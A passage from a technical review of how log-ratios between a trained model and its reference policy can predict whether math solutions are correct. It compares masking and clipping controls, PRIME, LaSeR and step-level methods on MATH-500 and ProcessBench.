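The most direct control is to rewrite answers while keeping their content fixed. For answer boxes, a program can add or remove the box and recompute the score. In the triangle example, this would reveal the difference of 5.4 between the two endings. For tone or language, another model could rewrite every answer, right and wrong, in the same style. The verifier should then mark the new versions, because the rewriter may correct or introduce mistakes. If the AUROC falls after rewriting, it could be because the original score depended on style, or because the new text is unlike anything either model would write, which could make both models' probabilities less informative.

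Masking leaves the template tokens in the text but omits their log-ratios from the sum. In the triangle example, masking the endings gives both right answers 0.80 and the wrong one −1.20, so the right answers rank higher. It is harder to choose which tokens to mask. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) sorts tokens into mathematical words and symbols, connecting words used in reasoning, and everything else. Masking the connecting words would remove words such as "wait" from the sum, though they may mark a useful change of direction, and the token-swapping experiments showed that even ordinary words can affect accuracy. *RLCSD* (2026) ranks tokens by the divergence between a teacher and a student to see whether connecting words dominate. The same ranking would show which tokens a proposed mask would remove from the sum.

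Masking a token also can't undo its effect on the text that follows. When Kim and No removed the first token from finished answers, the remaining text still differed in meaning depending on what that token had been. Masking "Answer" would therefore remove that token's log-ratio from the score but keep those of the direct answer that follows it.

Clipping, a milder option, limits how much any one token can contribute. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* clips each token's contribution in training because style tokens have disproportionately large divergences. *When Clipping Reverses Correction* (2026) warns that such clipping also changes the direction in which training corrects the student. Clipping a finished score doesn't affect training, but it can still change the ranking, since a large log-ratio may come from a decisive step as easily as from a stock phrase. Reporting results at several limits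 would be sensible.

Scoring answers from only one model rules out differences in authorship, but the answers can still differ in format. In Lyu's multiple-choice tests, the trained models used a box in some answers and not in others. A stricter test could compare right and wrong answers to the same problem that also share a format. *DualOPSD* (2026) measures the difference in style between two models with nine features, including line breaks, headings, bullet points and bold text, and these could also be used to match answers.

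These examples of masking, clipping and paraphrasing come from preference training and from distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher. The studies by Lyu and by Wei and colleagues used RLVR pairs, but their controls changed the grader and the opening of generated answers. Neither study tested whether a log-ratio still separates right answers from wrong ones when the wording is the same.

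## Ratios and other signals trained to predict correctness

Most of the log-ratios discussed so far were by-products of training for another purpose. Researchers have also trained log-ratios directly to predict whether answers are correct. A by-product is unlikely to predict correctness better than a ratio trained to do so, so these results give a rough ceiling for the by-products' accuracy. If the trained ratios predict correctness well, the problem with the by-products lies in how the models were trained, not in the use of a ratio.

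### Fitting the whole ratio to the mark

The idea goes back to Yuan and colleagues in December 2024. They treat β times the sequence log-ratio as a classifier's raw score. The logistic function σ turns that score into a predicted probability that the answer is right, and training minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,r\,\log \sigma\big(\beta L(y)\big) - (1-r)\,\log\big(1-\sigma(\beta L(y))\big)$$

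where *r* is the mark. The loss is small when right answers have large positive log-ratios and wrong answers have large negative ones. With β at 0.05, the value they used, a sequence log-ratio of 59 corresponds to a predicted probability of 95 per cent, and one of −59 to 5 per cent.

The same model also scores single steps, by adding up the log-ratios of the step's tokens and multiplying by β. The method is attractive because it needs only the final marks, while other process reward models, which score each step of a solution, usually need a label for every step. Math-Shepherd, a well-known method, gets those labels by sampling several continuations from each step and checking how many end correctly. Yuan and colleagues estimate that this takes about 39 times as much computation as their own approach.

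They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 33,000 mathematics problems, with eight of its own graded solutions to each, and used the original model as the reference policy. Three models then wrote answers to MATH-500, and each answer received the score of its lowest-scoring step. The table gives best-of-64 accuracy in percent, except in the last column, which averages accuracy across best-of-4, best-of-16 and best-of-64 for all three models.

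| Score used to pick the answer | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (a single attempt) | 9.6 | 44.6 | 63.2 | 39.1 |
| Log-probability under the untrained Llama-3.1-8B | 18.4 | 52.2 | 71.0 | 45.8 |
| Math-Shepherd, retrained on the same data | 26.8 | 52.8 | 68.8 | 47.8 |
| Log-ratio, cross-entropy loss | 28.0 | 53.0 | 67.2 | 48.4 |
| Log-ratio, DPO loss | 28.8 | 57.0 | 72.2 | 50.4 |

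The DPO loss trains the ratio on pairs of answers to the same problem, one right and one wrong. The ratios trained with DPO and with cross-entropy both clearly contain information about correctness, and the cross-entropy version almost tripled Mistral's accuracy. With 500 problems, accuracy differences of a point or two mean little.

The untrained model's log-probability alone provided a surprisingly large part of the trained ratios' gains on MATH-500. The model had not been trained on these correctness marks, though its developers had already trained it on preferences. On average, its log-probability achieved 72 per cent of the cross-entropy ratio's gain over a single attempt and 59 per cent of the DPO ratio's. On the 70-billion-parameter model's answers, it beat the cross-entropy ratio at best-of-64.

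When Yuan and colleagues scored answers by the DPO-trained model's log-probability alone, without subtracting the reference policy's, the best-of-64 accuracies were about the same, at 27.8, 57.6 and 73.2 per cent. Oh and colleagues found a small benefit from subtracting on agent tasks, so the effect may depend on the task and the pair of models.

A ratio that is good at selecting answers can also come from a model that has become worse at solving problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 45.2 per cent of MATH-500 before this training, but only 28.6 per cent after training with the cross-entropy loss and 25.8 per cent after training with DPO. Of the four losses that Yuan and colleagues tried, only KTO improved the model's own accuracy, to 46.6 per cent, and it produced the worst scores for selecting answers.

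This looks paradoxical, since the trained ratio ranked right answers above wrong ones. If the accuracies reflect plain sampling, the total probability of right answers fell to 0.63 times its former value, and that of wrong answers rose to 1.30 times. The extra probability probably went to wrong answers that the original model almost never produced. Those answers would have very high log-ratios, but they were too rare to appear in the training data or among the 64 candidates.

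### Updating the ratio during reinforcement learning

Such blind spots matter much more when the ratio serves as a reward, because reinforcement learning moves the policy towards whatever scores highly. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, therefore keep retraining the ratio on the policy's latest answers. Their method, PRIME, starts with three copies of one fine-tuned model: the policy, the reward model and the reference. Each round has four stages:

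1. The policy writes several answers to each problem (four in the main run), and the verifier marks them.
2. The reward model and the reference compute a log-ratio for every token, which becomes that token's reward.
3. The cross-entropy loss updates the reward model on the same answers and marks.
4. The policy's update combines the token rewards with the verifier's marks.

At the start, every token reward is zero because the reward model and the reference are identical. Cui and colleagues compared this reward model with one that they had trained on 500,000 extra examples and then left fixed. The fixed model was more accurate at first at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it got worse as the policy changed, while the updated models improved. After 240 steps, adding PRIME to RLOO, a relative of GRPO, raised average accuracy over seven mathematics and programming benchmarks from 36.9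 to 41.0 per cent.

Accuracy fell after Yuan and colleagues' training, which suggests why the reward model has to be separate from the policy. Training a ratio to predict correctness can make the model worse at answering questions. Yang and colleagues attribute the fall to the constant β log *Z(x)*, which is part of the solution to the reinforcement learning problem but is missing from the classifier's target. Cui and colleagues mention a related limit. Because probabilities sum to 1, the cross-entropy loss can't reach zero. If the reference model is right 20 per cent of the time, the right answers can't all have log-ratios above 1.61, which at a β of 0.05 is a predicted probability of only 52 per cent. Wrong answers can still have far lower scores, so the log-ratio can still rank right answers above wrong ones.

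The ratio that Cui and colleagues trained belongs to PRIME's reward model. Comparing the released policy with its starting checkpoint therefore gives a different log-ratio, which is a by-product of training, as it is for any other model trained by reinforcement learning.

### Why good totals can hide bad step scores

The cross-entropy loss constrains only an answer's total score. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, argue that this leaves the scores of individual steps poorly determined. Suppose the second of three steps in a solution is wrong and the trained total is −2. The steps could score (0, −2, 0), (−2, 0, 0) or (+1, +1, −4). The loss is the same in all three cases, but only the first gives the wrong step the lowest score.

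Yuan and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because it only relates a partial answer's score to the model's own final scores for possible continuations. Most of those continuations never appear in training, and if the model scores them inaccurately, the partial score is wrong too.

Gao and colleagues' remedy is to train the score at every position. They use the mean log-ratio up to token *t*, multiplied by β:

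$$\bar{v}(t) = \frac{\beta}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \ell_i$$

The loss compares σ of this score with the answer's final mark at each position, then averages over positions. If an opening leads to a right answer in seven out of ten samples, the best prediction for that opening is 0.7. In practice, the loss also includes a margin that pushes the scores of successful and failed attempts further apart, and training uses equal numbers of each, so the result is not a calibrated probability. A right step in a failed attempt still gets a mark of 0, but over many samples the same step should also appear in successful attempts.

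They tested this on ProcessBench, a collection of mathematical solutions in which people have marked the earliest wrong step, if there is one. A model must identify that exact step or report that the solution has no error. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on solutions with errors and its accuracy on those without, so a model that gets 30 per cent of the first group right and 60 per cent of the second scores 40.

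The next table compares the new method with Yuan and colleagues' cross-entropy method, which Gao and colleagues retrained from the same starting models. Best-of-N is the percentage accuracy averaged over two math benchmarks and three values of N.

| Starting model | ProcessBench F1, earlier method | ProcessBench F1, new method | Best-of-N, earlier method | Best-of-N, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
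| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.4 | 39.1 | 25.1 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 | 45.6 | 46.7 | 46.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.9 | 34.0 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.0 | 38.3 | 20.3 | 20.7 |

The often-quoted gap between about 25 and 39 comes from the smallest Qwen model. It shrinks to 3.4 points with Qwen3-8B, so the remedy may matter less for larger models. The two methods select whole answers almost equally well for every model except the smallest, which shows that selecting answers well is weak evidence that a method scores steps well.

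Gao and colleagues attribute much of the earlier method's weakness to a change in format. They trained the scores on solutions with labelled stages such as "ASSESS" and "VERIFY", but ProcessBench solutions are laid out differently. This agrees with Razin and colleagues' finding that trained ratios rely on exact wording. The best-of-N answers came from the same model as the training data, so their format matched it.

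How the loss weights different positions also affects the results. On Qwen3-0.6B, giving later positions more weight raised best-of-N accuracy on MATH-500 from 45.2 to 46.5 per cent but lowered the ProcessBench F1 from 39.1 to 37.2. Giving earlier positions more weight lowered accuracy to 43.1 per cent and raised the F1 to 40.1. A ratio tuned to judge finished answers is therefore not the best one for finding where they went wrong, even when its training covers every position.

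### Moving the ratio to one token after the answer

Yang and colleagues rejected the summed log-ratio because it depends on length. Their method, LaSeR, instead trains a ratio that does not use the answer's tokens. It uses a token that the model's developers reserved and that never occurs in ordinary mathematical text. After the answer ends, LaSeR measures the probability that this token comes next, and treats a higher probability as a prediction that the answer is correct.

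The theory is the same as for whole answers, with the choice of verdict token in place of the choice of answer. In the formula for *Z*, the reference policy's probability for the reserved token replaces its chance of solving the problem. For Qwen2.5-7B-Base, the logarithm of that probability is about −23. With β at 0.1, *Z* exceeds 1 by only about two parts in a million, so the constant β log *Z* is almost zero and scores for different problems are on the same scale.

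Training adds a squared error to the usual RLVR loss:

$$\Big(\beta \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(z \mid x,y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z \mid x,y)} - r\Big)^2$$

where *z* is the reserved token. For a right answer, the target log-probability is −13, and for a wrong one it stays at −23. The token remains so improbable in both cases that the model should almost never write it, which limits the interference with its reasoning. At test time, a score above 0.5 counts as a verdict of "right".

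The reference policy's log-probability for this token barely varied across 300 answers, so Yang and colleagues replaced it with a constant. After 200 training steps, the verdicts were about as good with the constant (an average F1 of 79.4) as with the real reference (79.3). Using the constant means that the score, originally a ratio between two models, depends only on one model's log-probability for the token.

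The next table compares models trained with GRPO alone and with LaSeR. F1 here is the harmonic mean of the verdicts' accuracy on correct answers and on incorrect ones, averaged over up to five mathematics benchmarks. The last two columns give the verdicts' overall accuracy on MATH-500.

| Model | F1, GRPO | F1, LaSeR | MATH-500 accuracy, GRPO | MATH-500 accuracy, LaSeR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker-3B | 51.0 | 72.5 | 58.2% | 77.0% |
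| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.2 | 79.6 | 76.5% | 88.0% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 38.8 | 77.6 | 52.9% | 90.1% |

This comparison doesn't test the same score with and without training, because the GRPO models gave written verdicts when prompted, while the LaSeR models used the reserved token. Each model also judged its own answers, so the models were judging different answers.

Accuracy can overstate how good a judge is when most answers are right. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B with LaSeR solved 82.8 per cent of MATH-500, so a judge that called every answer right would have had about 83 per cent accuracy, not far below 90.1, but an F1 of zero. A coin toss would get an F1 of about 50, which makes the GRPO models' scores look no better than chance, but F1 also penalises a bias towards one verdict. A judge that recognises 95 per cent of right answers and 35 per cent of wrong ones has an F1 of only 51, though its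 verdicts are informative. LaSeR weights right and wrong answers equally in training, which helps it on this measure. AUROC would have been a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on the judge's threshold for calling an answer right.

Comparing LaSeR with separate reward models avoids some of these problems, because all of them scored the same answers. On answers from the LaSeR-trained Qwen2.5-7B, the model's own score had an F1 of 79.6, compared with 77.4 for a process reward model of the same size and 80.0 for a 72-billion-parameter reward model. Average problem-solving accuracy was also 0.5 to 2 percentage points higher with LaSeR than with GRPO alone in all three cases.

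LaSeR worked less well outside mathematics. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on general questions, the verdicts' F1 during training was only 65 to 70. The scores of right and wrong answers overlapped on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of academic questions, and overlapped more on GPQA-Diamond, a harder set of science questions. The grades used in training came from a small language model instead of an exact comparison with the answer key, and errors in those grades may explain part of the drop.

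### Judging without a ratio

A model trained by reinforcement learning can also judge a solution in words. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) cites work by Feng and colleagues showing that such training can give a model some ability to score steps, even though nobody trained it to do so. When prompted to find the earliest error in ProcessBench solutions, DeepSeek-R1 had an F1 of 83.5 and QwQ-32B had 83.7.

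Both scores are far above the 45.6 of Gao and colleagues' best model, but they can't show that written judgement is better than a trained ratio. QwQ-32B has four times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-R1 is much larger than either. Both also reason at length before giving a verdict, while a ratio takes one pass through each of two models. These figures also aren't comparable with LaSeR's F1 of about 80, which comes from judging whole answers and doesn't require finding the faulty step.

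Smaller models don't reliably learn this skill. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, GRPO raised the F1 of written verdicts from 15.7 to 51.0 for OctoThinker-3B and from 32.9 to 49.2 for Qwen2.5-7B. But further GRPO lowered the F1 from 43.3 to 38.8 for Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning.

*CLUE* (2025) uses a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that it computes internally at each token. The method summarises each solution by how the hidden state changes from the start of the reasoning to the end. It averages these changes separately over past solutions known to be right and those known to be wrong, then classifies a new solution by which average its change is closer to. On AIME and GPQA, this selected answers at least as well as confidence scores based on token probabilities. The method doesn't change the model's weights, so it can only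 use information that the model already computes. Some of that information may be about length or difficulty, which would also separate right solutions from wrong ones.

These results suggest that a model can hold information about correctness that the probabilities of its answer tokens don't reflect. For example, the log-ratio of the end-of-answer marker is nearly the same for right and wrong answers, but LaSeR's prediction, taken immediately after that marker, separates most right answers from wrong ones. LaSeR's training may have created part of this signal, but the judgements by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B and the distances in *CLUE* required no such training. A model may therefore be able to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones even when the ordinary log-ratio doesn't separate them.
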